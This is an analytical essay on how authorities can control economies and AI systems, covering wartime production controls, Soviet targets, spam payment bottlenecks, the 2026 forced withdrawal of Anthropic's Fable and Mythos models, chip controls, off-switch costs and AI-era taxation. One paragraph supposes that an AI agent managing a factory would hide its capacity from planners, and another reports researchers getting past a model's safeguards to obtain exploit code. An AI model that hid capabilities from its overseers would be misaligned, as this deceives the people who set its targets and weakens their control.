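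Those contracts came from the Defense Plant Corporation, a government company that financed and owned about a third of the plant and equipment built during the war. Bossie and Mason (2020), in *The Public Role in Economic Transformation*, argue that the government's willingness to bear risk was decisive. For example, Wright Aeronautical had a contract for 12,000 aircraft engines but not enough factory space to make them. If it had borrowed to build a factory and the orders had then stopped, it would have been in serious trouble, so the government built the factory and leased it to the company for a dollar a year. Tax breaks for private investment achieved less, because firms mostly used them for safe projects they would probably have carried out anyway.

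Profit and public finance together explain the boom better than either does alone. Unlike a gold prospector, who risked his own money, Alcoa expanded when someone else took the risk.

Patriotism must have helped too, and The American Prospect credits the war with an ideological breakthrough that let Roosevelt intervene on a scale he could not manage during the Depression. Even so, the chairman of General Motors worried publicly that government factories might keep operating after the war. Tassava's article on the economic history site EH.net reports that many executives resisted converting their factories because competitors who kept making consumer goods would take their customers. An order that applied to every carmaker removed this problem, since none of them could gain by refusing to convert.

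Households gave up less than one might expect. *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* (Rockoff, 2025) notes that inflation-adjusted consumer spending was higher in every year of the war than in 1940. New Politics' *The Planning and Politics of Transformation* reports that the output of all non-war goods and services fell by 9% between 1940 and 1944. Both can be true if most of the fall was in goods such as new houses and civilian machinery, though price controls make any such figure uncertain. About a tenth of workers were also unemployed at the start, so much of the extra production came from putting them to work.

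The conversion was also wasteful. Direct control can change what an economy produces very quickly, but it is a poor way to make production efficient. Field estimates that American manufacturing productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) fell by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941. Factories hoarded materials, stood idle when supplies ran out, and had to learn to make unfamiliar products.

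### Black markets and the end of controls

Consumer goods were harder to control than metals. Steel came from a limited number of mills, which had to report their shipments, whereas meat passed through hundreds of thousands of farms and shops. The government fixed most prices and rationed petrol from 1942, and began rationing meat, shoes and processed food in 1943. If the legal price of a steak is 40 cents and a customer would pay 60, she and the butcher both gain from a secret sale at 50, and neither has a reason to report it. Criminals also forged petrol coupons, and some butchers sold cheap cuts at the legal price of better ones.

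The metal controls were also easier to remove than price controls. When the war ended, military orders collapsed and there was little left to ration. But households had saved money during the war because there was little to buy, and price controls had held back the inflation that spending those savings would have caused. In late June 1946 Congress passed a bill to extend price controls, but President Truman vetoed it as too weak, so they expired at the end of the month. A revised law restored them in July. Ranchers then kept cattle off the market while they waited for higher prices. Truman freed meat prices in October and most others in November, and consumer prices rose by about 18% over the year.

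The government revived the Controlled Materials Plan in 1951, during the Korean War, again to replace a confused set of priorities. According to Time, civilian producers had to scramble for whatever metal was left.

### Soviet targets

The Soviet Union tried to direct its whole economy this way for about sixty years. Its planners divided up materials, as the WPB did, but they also set output targets for factories and paid managers bonuses for meeting them. The results illustrated Goodhart's law. When planners measured window glass by weight, factories made it too thick, and when they measured it by area, factories made it too thin. Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because their plans were in tons.

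Planners also raised the target after a good year, which economists call the ratchet effect. In 1980 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out how much this weakens a bonus. Suppose a manager earns b for each ton above the target, planners add a fraction λ of the excess to the next target, and the manager values next year's money less than this year's at a rate r. An extra ton is then worth only

b × r/(r + λ)

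to the manager. If the bonus is 1 rouble, λ is 30% and r is 10%, the extra ton is worth 25 kopecks, because higher targets will take back the other 75. It was often safer to hide what the factory could do. The economist Joseph Berliner interviewed former Soviet managers in the 1950s and found that they routinely understated their capacity and overstated their need for materials.

American contractors had less reason to hide capacity than Soviet managers, because a bigger contract meant more profit and everyone expected the war to end within a few years. An AI agent running a factory under Soviet rules might hide more capacity than a human manager would, since a manager who expects to change jobs soon doesn't care much about the factory's future targets. For an agent that discounted the future by only 1% a year, the extra ton would be worth about 3 kopecks.

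### Spammers and their banks

Most wartime contractors wanted to sell to the government that controlled them. Spammers are a harder test because they had automated much of their business and had strong reasons to evade control.

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced how spam makes money. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months, visited the sites, and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They then followed the card payments to the sellers' banks. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods the spam advertised.

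Everything else the sellers needed was cheap to replace. A web address could cost less than a dollar, and a thousand hacked computers in Asia cost $5 to $10. But a seller that lost its bank needed at least five days, and often weeks, to arrange a new account for card payments. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks should refuse payments to the few banks that served spammers. They thought a blacklist of those banks could be updated faster than sellers could find new ones.

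Banks also typically held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. For a seller that takes $10,000 a day, losing a web address costs a dollar and a few minutes of sales, while losing its bank account costs at least $50,000 in sales. The seller may also forfeit the $90,000 to $180,000 that the bank has held back.

Card companies and brand owners soon tested the idea. Brand owners placed test orders, identified the seller's account and complained to the card company, which could fine the bank (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012, *Priceless*). A targeted account usually disappeared within a month. In the 48 cases that McCoy and colleagues followed, the seller's next sale went through a different bank 69% of the time and through the same bank 11% of the time. In about a fifth of cases, the researchers could not complete another purchase. That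 is barely more than the 18% for accounts that closed without a complaint, so complaints usually made sellers switch banks.

The effect was much greater on pirated software, because one large manufacturer complained about every seller and about each new account they opened. Banks that specialised in risky customers no longer wanted these sellers, and within weeks a participant in a Russian forum reported that all the programmes selling pirated software had closed. Online pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable, the complaints against them were less thorough, and most survived by changing banks.

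PayPal later froze the accounts of services that knock websites offline for a fee. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) found that this disrupted payments for most of the monitored services.

### Getting paid without a bank

Cryptocurrency gave some criminals a way round the banks. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019) examines emails that threaten to release sexual recordings of recipients who don't pay in Bitcoin. These blackmailers don't need a product, an online shop or a bank willing to accept card payments, and no card company can cancel the transfer.

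The victims still have to get Bitcoin before they can send it. *Give and Take* (2024) studied fake cryptocurrency giveaways that took $4.6 million through Twitter and livestreams. At least 58% of the victims paid through centralised exchanges, companies that buy, sell and hold cryptocurrency for customers. These exchanges could delay or block suspicious payments, as banks do, if someone identified the scammers' addresses quickly enough. Cryptocurrency is also less useful for selling to ordinary shoppers. McCoy and colleagues report that one large online pharmacy received more than 95% of its revenue through card networks.

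*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the abuse of online platforms, where accounts and traffic are cheap but ways to turn the proceeds into money are scarce. AI agents will probably widen this gap, because an agent can set up a thousand websites in minutes but can't speed up a bank's checks on a new customer.

The case for controlling a scarce input, such as steel, card payments or advanced AI chips, is that the authority doesn't have to understand the people or programs that use it. It has to find an input they can't do without, count it, and cut it off faster than they can replace it. One large manufacturer did this to sellers of pirated software, and it worked because the company pursued every seller. If some sellers can still use another bank or currency, the rest will learn to do the same.

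The delay that made bank accounts a bottleneck could also disappear. If banks compete for customers by letting their own AI agents approve new accounts in minutes, a seller that loses its account at one bank could be taking payments through another within hours.

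## The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

An AI agent usually relies on a model running in the model developer's data centres, so it stops working if the developer cuts off access. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most capable models, and Anthropic complied. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). About five hours later, ABC News reported in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) that both were offline.

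Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, three days earlier. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking, and anyone could use it. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to find weaknesses in important software.

The order required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, whether in Canada, China or Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans, though the order did not require this. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

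### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, without public notice, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had sent such letters to the chip designer Nvidia (HSF Kramer, 2026). The letter to Anthropic relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

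Both relied on strained readings of the law. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, as opposed to its code or its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought the law didn't already cover it. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from everywhere.

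The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) offers the government a better argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. If a model's answer helps someone build a cyberweapon, the answer itself might count as controlled technical information. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the order restricted the models rather than particular answers, and that the Commerce Department has previously held that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not release it.

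Legion, which makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The legal doubts made little difference in the meantime, because Anthropic obeyed the order before disputing it.

### Disputed reasons

In a letter briefly stating the official reason, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters journalists Freifeld and Shepardson in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details.

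Most of the rest came from people speaking outside formal channels. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown officials a way round Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Press reports named the partner as Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported for Fox Business that an unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

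Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed Amazon's role. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. Every other model Anthropic tested on the exploit task could also do it, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models and described the task so others can check it, whereas Lutnick's letter offered nothing comparable.

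Officials were evidently worried about more than one company, since OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners on 26 June, also at the government's request. But they treated Anthropic more harshly, and some observers suspected a grudge against the company. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order.

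### Where the users went

By Anthropic's count, Fable had reached hundreds of millions of people. British MP Alistair Carns wrote that companies in the UK had been testing the model and hospitals had been piloting it (CXM, 2026). More than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order (PYMNTS, *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*). Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, and Rozenshtein points out that they might have included researchers needed to fix the flaw.

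There is little evidence of serious disruption. Legion called its losses "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), but it was asking a court for help and had used Fable for three days at most. The research firm Gartner, in *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, thought the short time since the launch had limited the damage. The Next Web reported that developers went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to Anthropic's older Opus models.

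Some also tried Chinese models. The blog post *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026) counted the text customers sent through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's launch to 17.6% in the last week of June, while the share of the Chinese company Z.ai reached 6.7%. The post concludes that Z.ai took Anthropic's customers.

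Its figures support a weaker claim. OpenRouter's total traffic grew by a third in June, so Anthropic's models handled about 5.6 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in the last week of the month, up from about 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable's release. Z.ai had also just released a cheap new model, GLM-5.2, which would have attracted users anyway. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in that they can switch models very easily and sent less than 5% of their traffic to OpenAI.

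The Financial Times article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth weakened in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. Annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Most customers could manage without Fable, the model Commerce had withdrawn. By late August, it still accounted for only about 11% of what 70,000 businesses spent on Anthropic's tools, because it was expensive and older models could do most of the work.

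### The terms of its return

On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos again. The group had over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to the public the next day.

According to Lutnick's final letter, which Reuters saw, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

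Anthropic's own list of commitments goes further and includes early access for officials to powerful new models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and computing power for government research. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it stops harmless coding requests more often too and passes them to an older model. In less than three weeks, the government had gained a say over future releases without a vote in Congress.

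### Models that nobody can recall

The order worked because Fable ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. By contrast, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, under a licence that lets almost anyone use and change them. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, gives the size of the download as 1.51 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Neither the US government nor Z.ai can recall the copies. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that American rules have so far not covered published models, partly because nobody can contain them once they are out.

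These models are slightly behind the best American ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable. If the gap stays that small, withdrawing an American model keeps its abilities from the rest of the world for only a few months.

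Using the power also weakens it. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. Gordon quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who expects companies and governments to look at models from outside the United States. If a foreign bank moves its agents to GLM-5.2 on its own servers, another letter can't cut off its access to the model.

### Chips as the deeper bottleneck

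A downloaded model still needs hardware to run. At full precision, GLM-5.2's weights alone would fill the memory of eleven Nvidia H200 chips. A compressed version needs fewer. A determined company can get a dozen chips, but serving millions of agents takes many thousands.

The supply of such chips is concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips, and three companies make nearly all of the fast memory the chips use. The finished chips are also concentrated in a few countries. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China 15%, although its data covered only a fraction of the world's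 total.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese firms have found ways around the restrictions. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, most likely about 140,000. The range is so wide because nobody was counting the chips properly. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported the same year that TSMC had made more than two million chip components for China's Huawei, which ordered them through other companies. Chinese firms can also rent chips in other countries.

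Policy also shifted in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Huawei's chips have improved enough that Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on them (James, 2026, *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*).

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI companies, but they would be a poor way to stop a system already in use. A wartime shipyard that lost its steel allotment ran out of steel within months, whereas a data centre that can't buy new chips can keep running its old ones for years. To stop agents within days, a government would have to order data centres to shut down or drop particular customers. The American government could do this to a large share of the world's computing power, but to very little of China's.

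### Powers at the end of 2026

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that after June the framework is voluntary in name only. This seems right for any company aware of what happened to Fable, but the government's power to enforce the framework still comes from an export law that may not cover it.

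Three proposals in Congress would give the government firmer legal authority to block dangerous models, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would also create a regulator within the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three had become law by early December.

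Since 2 August 2026, a European Union statute has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict or withdraw them from the European market, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives the Commission leverage over any company that wants European customers, but it can't stop a model from running outside the EU. If it withdrew a model, European businesses would lose access while their competitors elsewhere kept it.

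AI companies can act faster than any of these authorities. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026. It then paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

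That speed is useful, but OpenAI was stopping its own research, which no hospital or shop relied on. Anthropic faced a harder choice in June because customers were already using Fable, and according to Sacks, it refused to withdraw the model until the government forced it to. Anthropic may have been right about the risk. But a company that earns money from a model has a reason to doubt evidence that the model is risky, so the company's own power to halt the model can't replace an outside authority.

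### Would anyone use the switch?

People have long worried that they would be unable to turn off machines they had come to depend on. The computer scientist Bill Joy brought this worry to a wide audience in 2000 with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in Wired. He quoted a passage by Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, which predicted that people would come to rely on machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide.

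People can reduce the cost of stopping a model by preparing a replacement. Suppose most shops in a country order their stock through agents that run on one model, and an outage costs $2 billion a day. If the shops need ten days to move to another model, stopping the first one costs $20 billion. If they have a tested replacement that takes over within an hour and does the job slightly worse, at a cost of $50 million a day, the same ten days cost about $600 million. A regulator who expects a fault in the model to do $5 billion of harm would stop it if the shops had the replacement, but not if they needed ten days to switch. The regulator is able to stop the model in either case, but will tolerate more harm before doing so when the shops depend on it more.

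Gartner recommends that companies list every process that uses an affected model, decide in advance which approved alternative each process should switch to, and pause any that can't tolerate a change in quality or behaviour. It warns that some work may have to go back to people. Companies can do this only if they still have staff who know how to do the work.

The June withdrawal was an easy test because Fable was only three days old, so few companies had rebuilt their work around it, and Anthropic could move users to older models running in the same data centres. An order against all of Anthropic's models would have been much harder to absorb. If a company that handles 40% of a country's AI work has to stop, its rivals immediately need two-thirds more capacity to replace it, and they can't quickly use the chips it leaves idle. The best time to block a model is therefore before its release,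 when nobody depends on it, although drift may not show until the model has been in use for years.

Easy switching helps an authority remove one faulty model, because the economy can carry on without it. But it makes it harder to stop something that agents do on every model, such as keeping rents high, because users who lose one model will go on doing the same thing with the next. The authority would then have to stop all the models at once, and only people or much simpler software could replace them.

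Keeping staff or a second system ready earns a business nothing on most days, and a competitor without these backups can charge less. Governments that want a usable off switch would probably have to require businesses to keep them, much as they require banks to hold capital.

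## Oil states and governments that do not need their citizens' taxes

A government will make businesses keep backups for their AI only if it cares enough about the people a failure would hurt. Elections give it one reason to care, and needing those people's taxes gives it another. Political scientists have spent decades studying countries where the need for taxes is weak because most government revenue comes from oil.

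In the early twentieth century, the rulers of Kuwait lived largely on money they collected from merchants. When Sheikh Mubarak raised taxes in 1910 to pay for a war, several leading pearl merchants moved to Bahrain in protest, and he had to give way to get them back. After Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946, its rulers stopped needing the merchants' money, so the merchants could no longer influence them by threatening to leave.

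Scholars call a country that relies on large payments from abroad a rentier state. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes several ways such payments could free a government from depending on its citizens. A ruler with oil can keep taxes low, and people who pay little tax have less reason to ask where the money goes. He can also win over potential opponents with jobs and contracts, and pay for a larger security force to control the rest.

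The comparison with oil states in *Gradual Disempowerment* rests on this reasoning. Unlike oil, AI could also replace the soldiers and police whom an oil state still has to keep loyal. If this is right, a government could be able to influence the economy through interest rates and shut AI systems off, but have little reason to do either for the public's benefit.

### Comparing countries

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy score from 0 to 10. He allowed for each country's income, the size of its Muslim population, whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of rich industrial countries, and its own score five years earlier. Countries that depended more on oil exports became less democratic. Being as dependent as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, which fits the theory, because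 the money from crops mostly goes to private growers and not to the state.

The effect was much smaller in richer countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people finds an oil field that produces $10 billion of exports a year. Ross's model predicts that its score will fall by 0.93 points within five years if the average income is $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if the average income is $8,000. The countries most likely to collect large AI profits are richer than either example.

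Ross mentions in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with its own past. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used this kind of comparison to challenge the whole theory in 2011. Oil states might be autocratic for reasons unrelated to oil, as Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo therefore tracked individual countries from 1800 to 2006, and found no tendency for them to become less democratic as their income from natural resources grew. They concluded that 45 of 53 countries that relied on these resources had either benefited politically or been unaffected. Venezuela, for example, was a dictatorship when its oil industry took off in the 1920s, and became a democracy in 1958 while it still lived on oil.

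*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) re-examined the same data and found that the relationship between oil and democracy changed over time. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. The difference was fivefold when only countries with at least $500 of oil per person were counted as producers. Haber and Menaldo were right that most oil states had become somewhat more democratic over the long run, but the other countries had moved much further.

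The dispute continues. Autocracies often publish little data, and when Lall used statistical methods to fill in the missing figures, the results supported Andersen and Ross. *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) also finds a change over time but dates it to the end of the Cold War, when autocracies without oil lost the foreign support that had sustained them. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used other measures of democracy and reached results closer to Haber and Menaldo's. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), still found substantial evidence against the theory, and large differences between regions.

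Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that Anar Ahmadov pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil harms democracy. Ross also disputes the suggestion that bad government causes dependence on oil. He argues that companies avoid exploring in badly governed countries, so these countries should have less oil than others if oil did not make government worse.

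The studies provide fairly good evidence that oil money helps autocrats stay in power once their governments control it, but the evidence on democracies is much less clear. According to Ross's review, some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that the effect depends on the country's wealth and how strong its institutions were. The evidence is therefore weakest for the possibility that most concerns writers on AI, which is that the government of an established democracy stops responding to its citizens.

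### Norway, Alaska and the Gulf

Norway had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades when Phillips Petroleum found a giant oil field off its coast in 1969. The government taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, owns much of the industry, and puts the proceeds into a fund that invests abroad. The fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for every Norwegian. Under a guideline from 2001, the government should spend only the fund's expected return each year, which it now estimates at 3%.

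Norwegians still pay substantial income taxes and a 25% tax on most of what they buy. The government has saved the oil money and so still needs taxpayers, which is why Norway never fully became a rentier state.

Alaska gave its citizens a more direct claim on oil money. In 1969 the state sold drilling rights for $900 million, and many residents thought legislators wasted the money. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the fund has paid every resident a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, but residents still watch the government, and politicians have won and lost elections over the size of the dividend.

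The dividend is less secure than the fund. In 2016, after a fall in oil prices left a large budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker halved the payment to about $1,000. The state's supreme court ruled a year later that the constitution did not guarantee the dividend, so elected politicians decide its size each year. Alaskans could at least contest the cut in court and at the next election, and they had courts and elections before they had oil.

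Kuwait's older institutions were weaker but still made some difference. In 1938 the merchants pressed the ruler into accepting an elected council, which he dissolved within months. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil later made the rulers of both Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants. Yet Kuwait, where the merchants had been stronger, had an elected parliament for most of the period from 1963 until the emir suspended it in 2024. The parliament could question ministers and vote them out.

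Even rulers who answer to nobody sometimes spend oil money on their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build hospitals and schools when they fear an uprising. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion, while the president of Equatorial Guinea faced no comparable threat. If AI makes surveillance and policing much cheaper, rulers will have less to fear from an uprising.

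### Do taxpayers demand more?

Ross also tested whether oil harms democracy because it keeps taxes low. When he added a measure of how much governments relied on taxing people and firms, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Low taxes seem to explain part of this effect, but cross-country data can't prove it, because governments that tax heavily differ from others in many ways.

Jonathan Weigel (2020) avoided this problem with an experiment in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. When the provincial government began collecting property tax door to door, he arranged for collectors to visit a random selection of the city's 356 neighbourhoods. Few residents had ever paid a formal tax. In the neighbourhoods that collectors visited, 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. Residents there were also about 5 percentage points, or 31%, more likely to attend a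 government meeting or submit an evaluation of the government's work. The average participant gave up time and money worth about a day's household income to do so.

Laura Paler (2013) ran a campaign with 1,863 people in one Indonesian district. She led some to think of the district's budget as their own tax money and others to think of it as a windfall from outside. The tax group was more willing to monitor the budget and to act against the politicians in charge. But when she also gave people better information about how the district spent its money, the windfall group cared about misuse too.

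Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues ran six other experiments in Ghana and Uganda and found little difference in how people reacted to the misuse of taxes, oil money and foreign aid. Taxation probably makes some people demand more of their government, particularly those it has ignored before, but publishing clear accounts may have some of the same effect.

None of these experiments tested whether a government gives in to its citizens because it needs their taxes. Suppose everyone lives on a monthly payment from the state and pays a fifth of it back in tax. The tax might make people watch the government more closely, as it did in Kananga. But they couldn't do what the pearl merchants did, because if a citizen refused to pay, the state would just send her a smaller payment.

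### A budget when wages shrink

Governments in rich countries still depend heavily on taxes from people who work. In the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, personal income tax and social security contributions each bring in about a quarter of tax revenue. Some of the income tax falls on dividends and pensions, but workers also pay much of the tax on consumption, which raises nearly a third. Taxes on company profits raise about 12%. The American federal government relies even more on people's incomes. In 2024 it got 49% of its revenue from individual income tax and 35% from payroll taxes.

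*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) assumes that the American government would collect about 15% of the capital income that AI generates, and compares this with the 25.9% average tax rate of households in the top fifth by income. The following example taxes capital income at 15% and wages at 26%, a rough stand-in for the actual rate on wages. National income starts at 100, and wages fall from 60% of it to 30%.

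| | Wages | Capital income | Tax on wages | Tax on capital | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 40 | 15.6 | 6.0 | 21.6 |
| Wages fall to 30%, no growth | 30 | 70 | 7.8 | 10.5 | 18.3 |
| Wages fall to 30%, income grows by half | 45 | 105 | 11.7 | 15.8 | 27.5 |

Without growth, revenue falls by about 15% while many more people need help. To maintain public services and replace all the lost take-home pay, the government would have to tax capital at about 51%. If AI also makes the economy 50% larger, revenue rises by 5.9 at current tax rates, while workers lose 11.1 in take-home pay. Raising the tax on capital from 15% to 20% would cover the difference.

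In the growing economy, the government can afford to support its people by taxing capital at a lower rate than it taxes wages today. But it may not choose to, because the owners of capital earn 70% of all income and can spend some of it opposing the tax.

In the fourth scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, productivity grows a percentage point faster each year and all the gains go to the owners of capital. After thirty years, federal debt is lower than official projections imply by 49% of national output. If the gains had also gone to high earners' wages, which are taxed at a higher rate, debt would have been lower by 94% of output. Supporting everyone directly would still be very expensive. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each person $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence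 and interest.

### What governments could tax instead

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that a government could raise from taxing labour. If s is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut back on work when taxes rise, the maximum is

s/(1 + ε·s)

as a share of total output. With ε at 0.5, this is 46% when wages are 60% of income, and 26% when they are 30%. The second figure would be just enough to replace all American taxes, but only with a tax rate of 87% on wages. As labour's share approaches zero, so does the revenue.

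Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying more on consumption taxes while people are still the main consumers. If a country adds 25% to all prices, someone with €100 gets €80 of goods and the state gets €20, whether the €100 came from a wage, a dividend or an inheritance. Waiting to spend the money doesn't avoid the tax, so people have no reason to save or invest less. They estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace every existing American tax.

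Poorer people spend a larger share of their income, so a consumption tax falls hardest on them unless the government returns the money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) raises this problem but still treats consumption taxes as central while labour's share of income declines. Suppose one person spends €25,000 a year, including €5,000 in tax, and another spends €250,000, including €50,000 in tax. If the government divides the revenue equally, each gets €27,500, and the poorer person gains €22,500 after tax.

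Korinek and Lockwood would also tax economic rents, which are profits beyond what an investor needs to make a project worthwhile. Examples are the value of bare land and the extra profit of a company with no competitors. Taxing rents doesn't discourage useful investment, but in practice they are hard to distinguish from rewards for taking risks.

Korinek and Lockwood would leave taxes on computing power and robots until much later, because these discourage investment. If AI systems eventually use most of what the economy produces for their own purposes, a tax on human consumption will miss most of the income. The government would then have to decide how much of the AI systems' capital to take each year. Taking more would give people more now but leave less capital to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual rate is the rate at which people discount the future, or around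 4%. AI companies would welcome the delay, and Korinek is an unpaid member of an Anthropic advisory council, but the case against taxing investment is standard in economics.

Some researchers would not wait to tax AI. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, which could happen soon. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz for AI companies to pay tax in shares, which would make the public a part-owner of those companies.

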